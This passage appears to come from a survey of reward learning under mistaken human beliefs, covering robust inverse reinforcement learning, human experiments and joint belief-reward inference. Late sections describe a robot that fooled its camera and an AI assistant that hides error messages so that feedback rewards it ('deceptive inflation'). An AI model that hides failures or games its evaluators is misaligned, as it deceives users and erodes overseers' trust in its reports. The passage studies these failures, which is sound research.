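The bound uses the fact that visit frequencies determine the return when rewards depend only on states. Each learner reproduces its own expert's visit frequencies, so the lost return is the gap between the best possible returns in the two environments. Lobel and Parr's sharper version of the simulation lemma also limits this gap. With half the l1 distance as the error, it gives bounds of about 0.43 and 33 instead of 0.9 and 99.

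This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem that tiny errors about the dynamics can make an inferred reward arbitrarily misleading. They measure error relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which may be small, while Viano and colleagues bound the absolute loss. They also study a different kind of mismatch. If a person avoids a safe ledge out of unfounded fear, the demonstrations show only the road, and a learner that matches them will take the road too.

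The argument also requires that the learner can reproduce the expert's visits, which may be impossible if, say, the expert's car is more agile. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation methods, describes one response by Cao and Sadigh, who train a model to recognise transitions that the learner can't make and discard the demonstrations that contain them. According to the survey, such a model can be hard to learn accurately.

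### Copying an expert's bad luck

Viano and colleagues use a three-state example to explain what goes wrong. From the start state, one action leads to a good state, worth 1 point per step forever, and the other to a bad state, worth −1 per step. In the learner's environment, the first action always leads to the good state. Suppose that in the expert's environment it leads to the bad state 10% of the time.

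The expert always picks the first action and still ends up in the bad state 10% of the time. The standard learner matches these frequencies, so it chooses to go to the bad state 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 7.2 instead of 9.

The l1 distance here is 0.2, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 18, ten times the actual loss of 1.8. The paper describes the bound as tight based on this example, but the example's loss grows in proportion to the horizon, while the bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

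Their robust algorithm attributes some of the expert's visits to an opponent that takes control with probability 1 − α at each step. It works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the reward for each state.
2. Find a policy for the player that earns as much of this reward as possible while staying somewhat random, given that the opponent will make the worst available move whenever it has control.
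3. Calculate how often the player and opponent together visit each state in the learner's own environment.
4. Raise the reward of states that the expert visits more often than this, and lower the reward of those the expert visits less often.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the frequencies match, then keep the player's policy and discard the opponent.

With no opponent (α = 1), this is the standard algorithm. In the three-state example, an opponent with a 10% chance of control accounts for all the visits to the bad state. The player can match the expert by always choosing the good action, and the learner earns the full 9 points once the opponent is removed.

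The opponent can only take actions that are available to the learner. If none of a robot's actions leads off a ledge, for example, the opponent can't simulate a gust of wind that would blow the robot off. The game is therefore less pessimistic than planning for every transition function in the set.

The general guarantee for the robust algorithm is weaker than for the standard one:

lost return ≤ R_max / (1 − γ)² × [γd + 2(1 − α)]

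If the opponent's chance of control is half the l1 distance, as in the example, the limit roughly doubles. The main support for the robust algorithm therefore comes from experiments.

### What the experiments found

Viano and colleagues tested the algorithm in four grid worlds and in Objectworld, where the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. Noise sent the agent to a random cell. The expert's noise level was 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20%, and the learner's was 0, 5 or 10%, giving 15 combinations for each environment. The discount factor was 0.99 in the grid worlds and 0.7 in Objectworld.

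The standard algorithm generally did worse as the expert's noise rose above the learner's, while the robust one stayed close to a policy trained on the true reward. The strength of the opponent determined how much extra noise the algorithm could handle. In one set of tests the learner's noise was 5%:

| Opponent's chance of control | Expert noise above which performance fell steadily |
|---|---|
| None (standard algorithm) | 5% |
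| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% |

However, the robust version sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one when the expert's environment had little noise. When the expert's noise was within 5 percentage points of the learner's, the version with the 10% opponent did worse than the version with the 5% opponent. The standard algorithm coped well when the expert's environment was less noisy than the learner's, presumably because the demonstrations then contained fewer accidents to copy.

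The main comparisons use whichever opponent strength performed best, which a designer wouldn't know in advance. Viano and colleagues suggest estimating the expert's dynamics and setting the opponent's chance of control to about half the estimated l1 distance. That requires some knowledge of the mismatch the method is meant to handle, though a rough estimate may be enough.

The theorem's bound is too loose to give much reassurance about mismatches this large. With noise levels of 0 and 20%, the l1 distance is close to 0.4, and at a discount factor of 0.99 the bound is nearly 40 times the largest possible return, far above any loss that could actually occur.

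Another test used continuous movement around a hazard. With some probability, the environment replaced the agent's action with a move towards the hazard. A robust version of a different inverse reinforcement learning method again did better than the standard version, on average over five runs.

### Recent robust imitation

More recent work applies the idea to larger models. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, start with a behaviour foundation model, which learns a wide range of behaviours from exploratory data before it is given a task. Their method then uses a few demonstrations to pick the behaviour that would imitate the expert best under the worst dynamics in a set. It needs data from only one environment.

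The faster of the two versions considers every distribution of visited states within a certain distance of the expert's, rather than searching over dynamics directly. If the dynamics may be off by a total variation error of ε, that distance is γε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.01, the distance is 0.09 when γ is 0.9 and 0.99 when γ is 0.99. The maximum possible distance is 1, so over long horizons the set includes almost any distribution. The slower version is less conservative because it includes only distributions that some valid transition function could produce.

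In three simulated environments with different bodies, both versions handled changed dynamics substantially better than the standard method and remained competitive when the dynamics stayed the same. However, both measure success at imitation by how closely the agent copies the expert's actions. If the ground becomes slippery, those actions may no longer be right, and an agent that copies them perfectly can still fall. For this reason, Viano and colleagues avoided rewarding actions.

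When a designer can instead observe the expert in several environments, slightly misjudging the expert's consistency does little harm. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the resulting loss grows with the square of the error.

### Sets that are too narrow or too wide

*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes the worst-case value as a lower bound on the true value. This holds only if the set contains the true dynamics. Suppose a designer puts the chance of a fall from the ledge between 0 and 3%, when it is really 30%. The worst case in the set is 0.97 × 6 − 0.03 × 100 ≈ 2.8, so the robot crosses with an apparent guarantee of 2.8 points. The true expected value is −25.8. A 95% confidence region will miss the truth one time in 20 even if its statistical assumptions hold, and it offers no protection if the ledge ices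 over after data collection.

Widening the set makes the robot overcautious, much as a large uncertainty penalty does. If the range extends to 30%, the robot always takes the road. If the road is closed, the robot stands still unless the top of the range is below about 5.7%. Planning for the worst case also ignores how likely each possibility is, so strong evidence that the ledge is safe makes no difference until the designer shrinks the set.

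*Robust Successor Features* (2026) criticises worst-case planning as too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. Softer methods average over the whole set or over its worst part. Domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many varied simulators, is a related approach. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the ledge is safe and a 5% chance that it causes a fall 30% of the time:

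| What the planner considers | Value of the ledge | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all possibilities | 4.4 | Ledge |
| Average over the worst half | 2.8 | Ledge |
| Average over the worst tenth | −9.9 | Road |
| Worst case only | −25.8 | Road |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the choice depends on how much weight the designer gives to bad outcomes, which is a value judgment as much as a technical one.

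### Worst-case planning with a false reward

Robustness to the dynamics doesn't repair a wrong reward. In case B of the ledge example, the person trusted a dangerous ledge, and the algorithm inferred that a fall is worth 6, the same as a safe arrival. If the chance of a fall is p, the robot values crossing at

(1 − p) × 6 + p × 6 = 6

The result is 6 for every value of p, so the worst case is also 6. The robot prefers the ledge to the road even if the uncertainty set includes dynamics under which it is certain to fall. In case A, the learned penalty keeps the robot off a safe ledge even when the ledge is the only route, and widening the uncertainty set can't make the robot more willing to take it.

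A planner can treat the reward as uncertain too, and Grand-Clément covers models of this kind. But this changes the robot's choice only if the set of possible rewards includes low enough values for a fall. In case B, if the learned value of a fall could be off by 10 points either way, it lies between −4 and 16. On a ledge with a 30% chance of a fall, the worst case is 4.2 − 1.2 = 3, so the robot still crosses. It would take the road only if the set included values below about −7.3.

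Uncertainty about the person's beliefs is a better guide to how wide that set should be. Suppose many comparisons show that the person values the ledge at 6 ± 0.5. If the person thinks the chance of a fall is b, then the inferred value of a fall is 6 ± 0.5/b. The algorithm assumes b = 0.3, which gives a range of about 4.3 to 7.7. If b could be as low as 0.005, the range runs from −94 to 106, because the choices of someone who hardly expects a fall reveal almost nothing about how bad it would be. A robot that planned for the bottom of that range would take the road.

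## Experiments with people whose beliefs were changed

How cautious a robot should be about an inferred reward depends partly on how strongly people's beliefs about the world affect their feedback. To measure this effect in real people, an experimenter has to change their beliefs about the dynamics without changing their goal.

### The same goal on stable and slippery ground

Shaheen and colleagues ran an online game in which 211 participants helped plan a route for Elfie, an elf who has to fetch a cookie. Each of the 20 maps was a grid of 6 by 12 tiles with 12 to 25 holes, and the start and the cookie were at opposite ends of one row. The goal was always to reach the cookie without falling into a hole. The most direct routes tended to run along the edges of the holes, so whether a detour was worthwhile depended on whether Elfie might slip.

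Participants first saw pictures of both dry grass and ice, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two surfaces. To get a baseline, they asked participants to draw their own routes and to rate how likely Elfie was to slip under each of two plans, one beside the holes and one away from them.

Next, each participant received one of two texts at random. One told them that the ground was stable and the cliff edges completely safe. The other warned that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Both texts added that tiles away from the edges were always safe, and neither gave any probabilities. Participants then rated the plan beside the holes again and gave feedback in three games, which came in random order and had five scored rounds each:

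- **Comparison:** they chose between two routes.
- **Correction:** they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- **Stopping:** they placed up to five obstacles, and the planner kept the route up to the obstacle and found a new way from there.

To score all three games on one scale, the researchers calculated the best routes for stable ground and for ground where a tile next to a hole causes a slip one time in three. A participant's feedback counted as more cautious, and scored higher, the closer their routes were to the slippery-ground routes and the further they were from the stable-ground ones.

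Elfie never walked any of these routes, so participants saw no slips or safe crossings that could change their beliefs during the experiment. This also means that neither group's belief was true or false. The experiment tests whether beliefs about the dynamics change feedback, which is a necessary step towards a false reward. It doesn't measure how false the reward would be, because Shaheen and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the answers.

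### How much of the effect ran through beliefs

The text could have changed people's feedback without changing their beliefs. For instance, some participants might have drawn long routes because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Mediation analysis tries to separate such effects from those of changed beliefs. It estimates the effect of the text on the belief, here the rated risk of slipping, and the relation between belief and feedback among people who read the same text. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the text's influence that appears to come from the change in belief. The rest is the direct effect.

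The results below are differences, in standard deviations, between people told the ground was stable and people told it was slippery. A negative number means the people told it was stable perceived less risk or were less cautious.

| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the text on perceived risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in caution per unit of perceived risk | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (the product of the two) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
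| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The intervals come from a simulation that drew a plausible value for each link and multiplied these values together, repeating this 20,000 times. Neither interval includes zero, so there is good evidence of an indirect effect on both surfaces.

The indirect and direct effects add up to about −1.07 on grass and −0.99 on ice. Reading a few sentences about the ground therefore shifted people's feedback by roughly one standard deviation, although their goal had not changed. By this estimate, perceived risk mediated a little over half of the effect on grass and about a third of the effect on ice.

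The total effect is more trustworthy than its split into an effect through belief and a direct effect. The researchers randomised the text, so the two groups should have been alike in everything else, but they could not randomise the belief itself. Someone with an anxious temperament may both rate the edge as risky and prefer long routes, which would make the belief look more influential than it is. Shaheen and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for each person's baseline rating and routes, but such adjustments are rarely complete. The split could also be wrong in the other direction. A single rating on a five-point scale measures belief crudely, and random noise in it would weaken the estimated link between belief and feedback, so part of the real influence of beliefs would be counted as a direct effect.

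Some of the direct effect could also come from people complying with the experimenters. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing how the ground behaved instead of telling people which route to choose. But describing cliff edges as dangerous comes close to advising people to avoid them.

### Comparisons, corrections and stopping

Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three feedback types, either in the link from belief to feedback or in the direct effect. The smallest p-value was 0.120. They conclude that switching feedback types, for example from comparisons to corrections, would not remove the problem.

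That conclusion is reasonable, because the three games depend on the same judgment about which route is better. But the result doesn't establish that the effects are equally large. Only about half of the participants saw each surface, so a moderate difference between the games could easily have gone undetected. The comparison between grass and ice is also uncertain. The estimated indirect effect was 0.267 larger on grass, with an interval from 0.641 larger to 0.102 smaller, so the data are compatible with no difference or a large one.

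The sample was narrow. About 97% of participants were affiliated with Arizona State University, most were undergraduates, and the average age was 20. Older people's beliefs would presumably affect their feedback too, but the size of the effect could differ.

A more important limitation is that the texts described two extremes. The cautious routes were calculated with a penalty of 100 points for a fall and 1 point for an ordinary step. Someone who believed they had a one-in-three chance of slipping would therefore expect to lose about 33 points on a single step beside a hole, while someone who believed the ground was stable would expect to lose 1. Real misconceptions are often much smaller. A driver may slightly overestimate a car's grip in the rain, and the experiment gives little idea of how much that would change their feedback. The researchers also note that planning a route on dangerous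 ground may be harder, which could itself affect people's answers.

### Beliefs about the agent's skill

Dandekar and colleagues study mistaken beliefs about the robot itself, which can also affect feedback. Preference models based on regret or advantage value each action as if the agent will act as well as possible afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues propose a belief-based model in which people's preferences also depend on what they think the agent can do.

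The ledge example, in which crossing the ledge safely is worth 6, falling −100 and taking the long road 2, shows why this matters. Suppose the ledge is solid but the robot stumbles off it 5% of the time. Crossing is then worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 100 = 0.7 on average, so the robot should take the road. A rater who assumes the robot never stumbles values crossing at 6 and approves of a clip in which it steps onto the ledge. Crossing would be right for a perfect robot, but this one loses an average of 1.3 points per trip by doing so. If the robot never stumbles but the rater thinks it does, the robot takes the road and loses 4 points per trip.

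Dandekar and colleagues compare the rater's beliefs with an ideal set of beliefs and bound how much worse the learned policy can be because of the mismatch. The bound has the form

disagreement / (1 − γ)

If the disagreement is 0.1, the bound is 1 point for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 10 points for 0.99. The bound grows with the effective horizon because the disagreement can lower the agent's score at every step.

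They also ran experiments with simulated raters in a grid world, varying how error-prone the agent was and how error-prone the rater believed it to be. Raters who assumed a perfect agent were often making a mistake. This is a problem for the usual theory of regret, which makes the same assumption.

Dandekar and colleagues used driving videos to influence what participants thought of an agent's abilities, then compared their stated preferences. They recruited 259 people, kept 146 and analysed 46 in each group. The groups' preferences differed significantly (p = 0.015), with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Ignoring ties, a random person from the higher-scoring group would score above a random person from the other group about 66% of the time. That effect is modest, and excluding more than two-fifths of the recruits could have biased the comparison if the exclusions affected the groups differently.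 Still, the result agrees with the elf experiment in suggesting that a brief intervention can change the preferences people express without changing their goals.

Beliefs about skill and beliefs about the world can lead to identical choices. Someone who thinks the ledge crumbles 5% of the time and someone who thinks the robot stumbles 5% of the time both value the crossing at 0.7, and no number of comparisons with that robot and ledge would distinguish them. But if engineers replace the robot with one that has better balance, the worry about stumbling should disappear while the worry about crumbling should remain.

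Beliefs about skill also go out of date faster. Training is meant to change the agent's behaviour, so a rater who judged its abilities correctly in the first week may be wrong by the third, while the ledge has barely changed. Dandekar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep raters' beliefs about the agent current.

The boundary between the two is partly a modelling choice. If a robot's motors sometimes carry out the wrong command, an engineer can treat this as a flaw in the policy or include it in the transition function as another source of uncertainty about the results of actions. The algorithm and the person can make this choice differently, but they need to account for the same failures for the feedback to be interpreted correctly.

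### Which score people's choices fit

A person's beliefs about the dynamics can affect a comparison only if the person uses them to score the options. The main human data on this come from the delivery study by Knox and colleagues, in which regret predicted people's choices better than partial return. Participants judged clips of a van on a 10-by-10 grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface. Coins added a dollar, and roadblocks subtracted one.

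Knox and colleagues checked whether people did more than add up the money in a clip by looking at pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same amount. Among these pairs, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more from start to finish, with a correlation of at least 0.3. A rater who used only partial return would not show this tendency.

The choice of score mattered when data were scarce. Knox and colleagues divided the 1,812 human answers into batches and trained a reward on each. With about 18 to 90 answers per batch, the algorithm that assumed regret reached near-optimal driving more often than the one that assumed partial return. With about 180 or more, both always reached it. However, the researchers had collected a second set of clips purely to help the partial-return algorithm. Without those clips, it had performed worse than a van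 moving at random.

These participants knew the rules of the game, so their choices don't show how people with false beliefs score clips. The elf experiment provides some evidence on this, although its designers did not set out to compare scores. In the comparison game, participants chose between routes drawn on a map, with no slip shown. People who scored only what was drawn would give the same answers whether the text described the ground as stable or slippery. So would people who used bootstrapped return, because its expectations cover only what happens after the final tile. The text about the ground could matter only to people who considered what might go wrong along the way, as people do when they judge the quality of the decisions.

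If people judge plans in this way, even Marklund and Van Roy's method fails to keep false beliefs out of the reward. The evidence that they do is limited, because Shaheen and colleagues did not report a separate effect for the comparison game, and people may judge a plan differently from a recording. A recording shows whether the robot fell, so people have less reason to imagine a fall that did not happen.

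Changing the question may help keep people's beliefs out of their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group which path they preferred and another which path had "better immediate outcomes". The second group's choices fit partial return slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant with nine people per group. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference, possibly because untrained people already tend to judge decisions.

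The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, a good decision could lead to a bad result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked ten people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. The question instead moved their choices significantly towards regret, the score that ignores luck. Designers who want raters to use a particular score therefore have to test whether a question has that effect. Tests on groups this small can give only a rough answer.

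### Whether watching corrects false beliefs

Shaheen and colleagues agree that experience could correct a user's false beliefs, but doubt that it will always be enough. A person who thinks the ledge is dangerous could watch the robot cross it safely, change their mind and give better feedback, but a cautious user may never let the robot try.

Suppose the ledge is safe, but a person thinks there is a 90% chance that it causes a fall 30% of the time and a 10% chance that it is safe. Each safe crossing they watch multiplies the odds that the ledge is dangerous by 0.7. After 12 safe crossings, they put the probability that it is dangerous at about 11%, low enough to prefer the ledge to the road. If they stop the robot every time, they see no crossings and the probability stays at 90%.

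Unlike unfounded fear, which can last indefinitely, unfounded trust tends to last only until the first accident. Suppose the ledge does cause a fall 30% of the time, but the person is 90% sure that it is safe. They value the crossing at about 2.8, so they let the robot go. After three or four attempts on average, the robot falls and breaks, and the person learns that the ledge is dangerous.

If accidents are rare, that can take a long time. If one crossing in 1,000 ends in a fall, there is an even chance that the first 690 or so will all be safe, and each safe crossing makes the person more confident. And if a fall is bad enough to matter at those odds, nobody would want to learn about the risk by falling.

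Shaheen and colleagues found no sign that the type of feedback changes how strongly beliefs affect answers, but it does affect whether people see evidence that could correct those beliefs. Someone who stops the robot doesn't see that evidence, while someone who compares recordings can, as long as some of the recordings show the supposedly dangerous action. A developer could also arrange a supervised trial with a safety line, so that the cautious person sees the crossing without risking the robot.

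Shaheen and colleagues cite research on risk perception suggesting that beliefs often resist contrary evidence, and they suggest that people may attribute an unexpected result to other factors. For example, someone who fears the ledge might attribute a safe crossing to luck. That would be reasonable after a single crossing, since a ledge with a 30% chance of a fall is crossed safely 70% of the time.

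Footage can also mislead viewers. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI described a simulated robot that was trained on human judgments to grasp objects. It learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. More footage from the same camera would have done little to correct the viewers' mistake.

Researchers have asked people to judge a language model's advice before and after seeing its results, but the elf experiment could not test the effect of seeing results because its participants never watched Elfie walk a route. Shaheen and colleagues leave this to future work. A natural follow-up would let half of the participants watch Elfie walk, then measure their beliefs and feedback.

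If watching does change people's minds, the dataset still contains the labels they gave earlier. Someone who has seen a dozen safe crossings may start to favour the ledge after many times choosing the road. An algorithm that pools these answers will treat the change as noise or as a mild dislike of the ledge, unless it keeps track of what the person had seen when they gave each answer.

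## Inferring goals and beliefs together

To interpret a person's feedback correctly, an algorithm must account for what they believe about the dynamics. One proposal is to estimate those beliefs along with the reward. But behaviour depends on both, so a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other.

### One behaviour, two explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give a poker example in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Alice has a full house, and only one hand would beat it. Her opponent Bob has been playing very confidently, which suggests he might have that hand. Alice calls instead of folding, so the better hand wins the money.

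Alice may have called because she wants the money and worked out from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may have called because she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judged from his manner that he had the better hand. The two goals are opposites here, but each leads her to call when paired with the corresponding belief about who has the better hand.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for everything that turns a person's reward into behaviour, including false beliefs and reasoning errors. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The proof is trivial because one such planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

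Preferring the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well can lead to an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, two of the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way, and that they value each action for its own sake and never look ahead. Both need little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but do not prove it.

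Simplicity provably can't be used to distinguish a reward from its opposite, as long as the programming language can express a reversal briefly. If we reverse every reward in a sensible explanation and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is about as short.

More observations don't help, because the proof already assumes the algorithm knows what the person would do in every situation. The problem is easier if the planner is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a reward learned from behaviour in sufficiently different environments transfers to new ones.

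People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that an algorithm would need similar assumptions.

### What remains uncertain if people reason well

In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) reply that the impossibility result applies only when the person's way of reasoning is unknown. If the algorithm assumes that people reason well from their beliefs, each combination of reward and beliefs predicts one pattern of behaviour. This answers part of the objection, but they acknowledge that different combinations can still predict the same pattern.

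The ledge example shows how. Suppose a person values crossing at −25.8, and the algorithm knows that a safe arrival is worth 6. Several combinations fit:

| Believed chance of a fall | Value of a fall that fits |
|---|---|
| 10% | −312 |
| 30% | −100 |
| 60% | −47 |

A second task with a known goal would make it possible to infer the person's belief separately from their goal. Suppose the person also plays a game on the same ledge that gives 6 points for a safe arrival and −20 for a fall, and values a crossing at −1.8. They must think the chance of a fall is 30%, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−20) = −1.8. If they hold the same belief in the real task, a fall there is worth −100 to them.

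### Estimating rewards and dynamics at once

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for estimating the reward, the demonstrator's believed dynamics and the true dynamics from demonstrations. The method looks for the combination that makes the demonstrations most probable. The demonstrator's choices depend on the reward and the believed dynamics, while the results of those choices depend on the true dynamics.

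In their experiments, however, they assumed that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics. A simulated traveller crossed a landscape taken from satellite images, where a step in the intended direction succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. Under this assumption, a traveller who avoids a forest shortcut provides evidence that the forest is hard to cross, even if nobody tries it. The method needed far fewer demonstrations than two standard ones to predict the traveller's behaviour well. But if a real person avoided a safe forest out of fear, the same inference could put their false belief into the agent's world model.

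Without such an assumption, the estimates can drift. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that an algorithm can account for an expert's action either by assigning it a higher reward or by inferring that the expert expected better results from it. Unless the method constrains both estimates, it can't distinguish a high reward from an expert's false optimism.

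### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

Reddy and colleagues instead learn the person's beliefs first, from tasks whose goals are known, and then use those beliefs to infer goals in new tasks. They assume the person's beliefs stay the same across tasks and that the person acts nearly optimally given those beliefs.

One known task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs. If the data only show the person steering towards one target, the algorithm can explain every action by assuming that the person expects to reach the target immediately. With several targets, the same set of beliefs has to explain how the person steers towards each of them.

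In a simulated grid world, the user was confused about which button moved them in which direction. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user knew the buttons, failed to learn their reward. It succeeded when it used beliefs first learned from known tasks. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

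Reddy and colleagues also tested their method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense if the game ran more slowly. The assistance system then replaced each command with the one whose real effect was closest to what the player seemed to expect.

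Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without it, and the order varied between players. With help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the assistance works, but weaker evidence that the algorithm identified the players' beliefs. The assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which may have made the game easier whatever the players believed. Reddy and colleagues also note that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. In the human study, the algorithm inferred where players were trying to go next. Only the simulations tested whether the method could recover a reward.

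### Learning both from ratings

Gong and Zhang estimate rewards and beliefs together from people's ratings of a robot's behaviour. They assume that the rater imagines how the robot should act, given the rater's own goals and beliefs, and then judges how closely the robot's actions match. For a clip with n actions,

predicted rating = highest rating × [π(a_1 | s_1) × … × π(a_n | s_n)]^(1/n)

where π is the policy the rater imagines. If that policy gives the three actions in a clip probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the predicted rating on a five-point scale is 5 × 0.4 = 2.

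Their method uses variational inference, which approximates a probability distribution that is too hard to calculate exactly. It works as follows:

1. Start with one probability distribution over rewards and another over the rater's beliefs about what each action does.
2. Draw a sample of rewards and beliefs from these distributions.
3. For each combination in the sample, calculate the policy that the rater would expect from the robot.
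4. Use that policy to predict the rater's score for every clip.
5. Shift the distributions towards combinations that predicted the real scores well, while keeping them reasonably close to the starting assumptions.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the distributions settle.

Gong and Zhang tested this with a simulated rater who thought that the robot's "up" and "down" commands were reversed. Their method's error in the learned reward was 12.2, compared with 16.4 for an adapted version of Herman and colleagues' method. When they instead assumed that the rater knew the true dynamics, the error rose to 26.7 and the learned preferences were roughly the opposite of the real ones. This happened because a rater who wants the robot at the top approves when it chooses "down", and the algorithm then infers that the rater wants it at the bottom.

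They found a similar reversal with real people. Participants rated a robot that fetched coffee and could use an umbrella in the rain, at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a simpler mobile robot. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but the humanoid group rated spilling as more likely than the other group (3.58 against 2.92 out of 5). The humanoid group also said they cared more about their robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). The joint method correctly inferred from the ratings that they cared more, but when it assumed that people knew the true spill rates, it inferred that they cared less.

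This is the most direct evidence here that ignoring false beliefs can reverse an inferred preference in people, but the study was small. Each group had 12 valid responses out of 20, and the differences in stated beliefs and preferences were only modestly significant (p = 0.047 and p = 0.027). The reversal was also in which group cared more, so it doesn't show that the algorithm got any individual's preferences backwards.

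Estimating people's errors doesn't always work better than ignoring them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) compared the two approaches on simulated people with various planning biases. Learning the bias usually led to better rewards, but assuming optimal behaviour did better in some cases without noise. The paper suggests that a biased person may still end up in the best place, and the agent only needs to know where that is.

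Recent work has extended the problem more than it has solved it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning, noting that earlier methods, including Reddy and colleagues', assume that a person's policy doesn't change over time. *MA-UITD* (2026) estimates the beliefs of several interacting agents from their behaviour, then uses those estimates to infer their rewards. It leaves inferring beliefs and rewards jointly to future work. Mechergui and Sreedharan, in *Expectation Alignment*, apply a related idea to rewards that people specify themselves, using the person's beliefs about the agent to help detect a badly specified goal.

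### False beliefs about what the agent did

A person may understand how the world works without knowing what has happened in it. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 3, a failed one −5, and leaving the computer alone 0. Attempts succeed half the time, and the user takes an empty log to mean that the assistant did nothing.

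| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the user, judging by the log |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | 0 |
| Tries to install and reports errors | −1 | −1 |
| Tries to install and hides errors | −1 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 |

A standard algorithm assumes that the user saw everything, so it learns the values in the last column and trains the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, where the agent accepts a worse actual result to make a better impression, for example by cluttering the output with unnecessary detail. They prove that when the state fully determines what the person sees, any policy that a standard algorithm would rate as best but that isn't truly best has at least one of these faults.

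If the algorithm correctly modelled how the user interprets an empty log, it could fix the error. It would treat the user's score for a hidden failure as a score for doing nothing, and learn from the visible failures that a failure is worth −5. But if the assistant had hidden every failure, the feedback would contain no information about how bad failures are. Lang and colleagues find examples where modelling the person's beliefs recovers the right values, even if the belief model is slightly wrong, and others where the feedback also fits reward functions that could lead to arbitrarily large losses.

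Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a more general condition for success. They describe each piece of behaviour by the features that matter to the person, such as whether code works and whether it has a security flaw. The person's score depends on the features they think are present. The algorithm can recover the value of all possible behaviour if it knows these perceived features for each example, and if the true features of anything the agent might do can be written as a weighted sum of them, with positive or negative weights.

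In one of their examples, a reviewer approves code with a security flaw they failed to notice. If the reviewer never notices a flaw in any of the code they review, their feedback fits a reward function that favours flaws. One more review can fix this. Suppose the reviewer gives the code with the unnoticed flaw 5 points, and gives otherwise identical code with an obvious flaw −20. A flaw must then be worth −25, so the algorithm can lower the first code's score to −20, even though the reviewer still hasn't noticed its flaw.

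The algorithm needs information about both the flaw and the reviewer's failure to notice it. Lang and Forré accept that an exact model of people's beliefs is unrealistic. They prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity under the broader model. They suggest building one from large AI models, whose internal representations may contain the concepts people use, but they did not test this. A broader model can leave more ambiguity, so it may need more varied feedback. If the AI system under review is the only one that can detect the flaw, people need some other reason to trust its account of what they missed.

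### Does modelling beliefs reduce the error?

A sceptic could say that these methods only replace one source of error with another. The designer no longer assumes that people know the true dynamics, but does assume that the algorithm infers people's beliefs correctly. Skalse and Abate's sensitivity theorem also applies to this new assumption, so even a slightly wrong estimate of a person's beliefs can remove the worst-case guarantee.

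But assuming that people know the truth is also a model of their beliefs, and it may be a much worse one. Suppose a person thinks that a safe ledge causes a fall 30% of the time, and an algorithm estimates this belief at 25%. The algorithm infers that the person values a fall at −121 instead of −100, which is close enough for most purposes. If it assumes the person knows that the ledge is safe, it infers that the person dislikes ledges.

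A good belief model can also identify feedback that contains no information about the question at hand, such as a person's approval of a dangerous ledge they are certain is safe.

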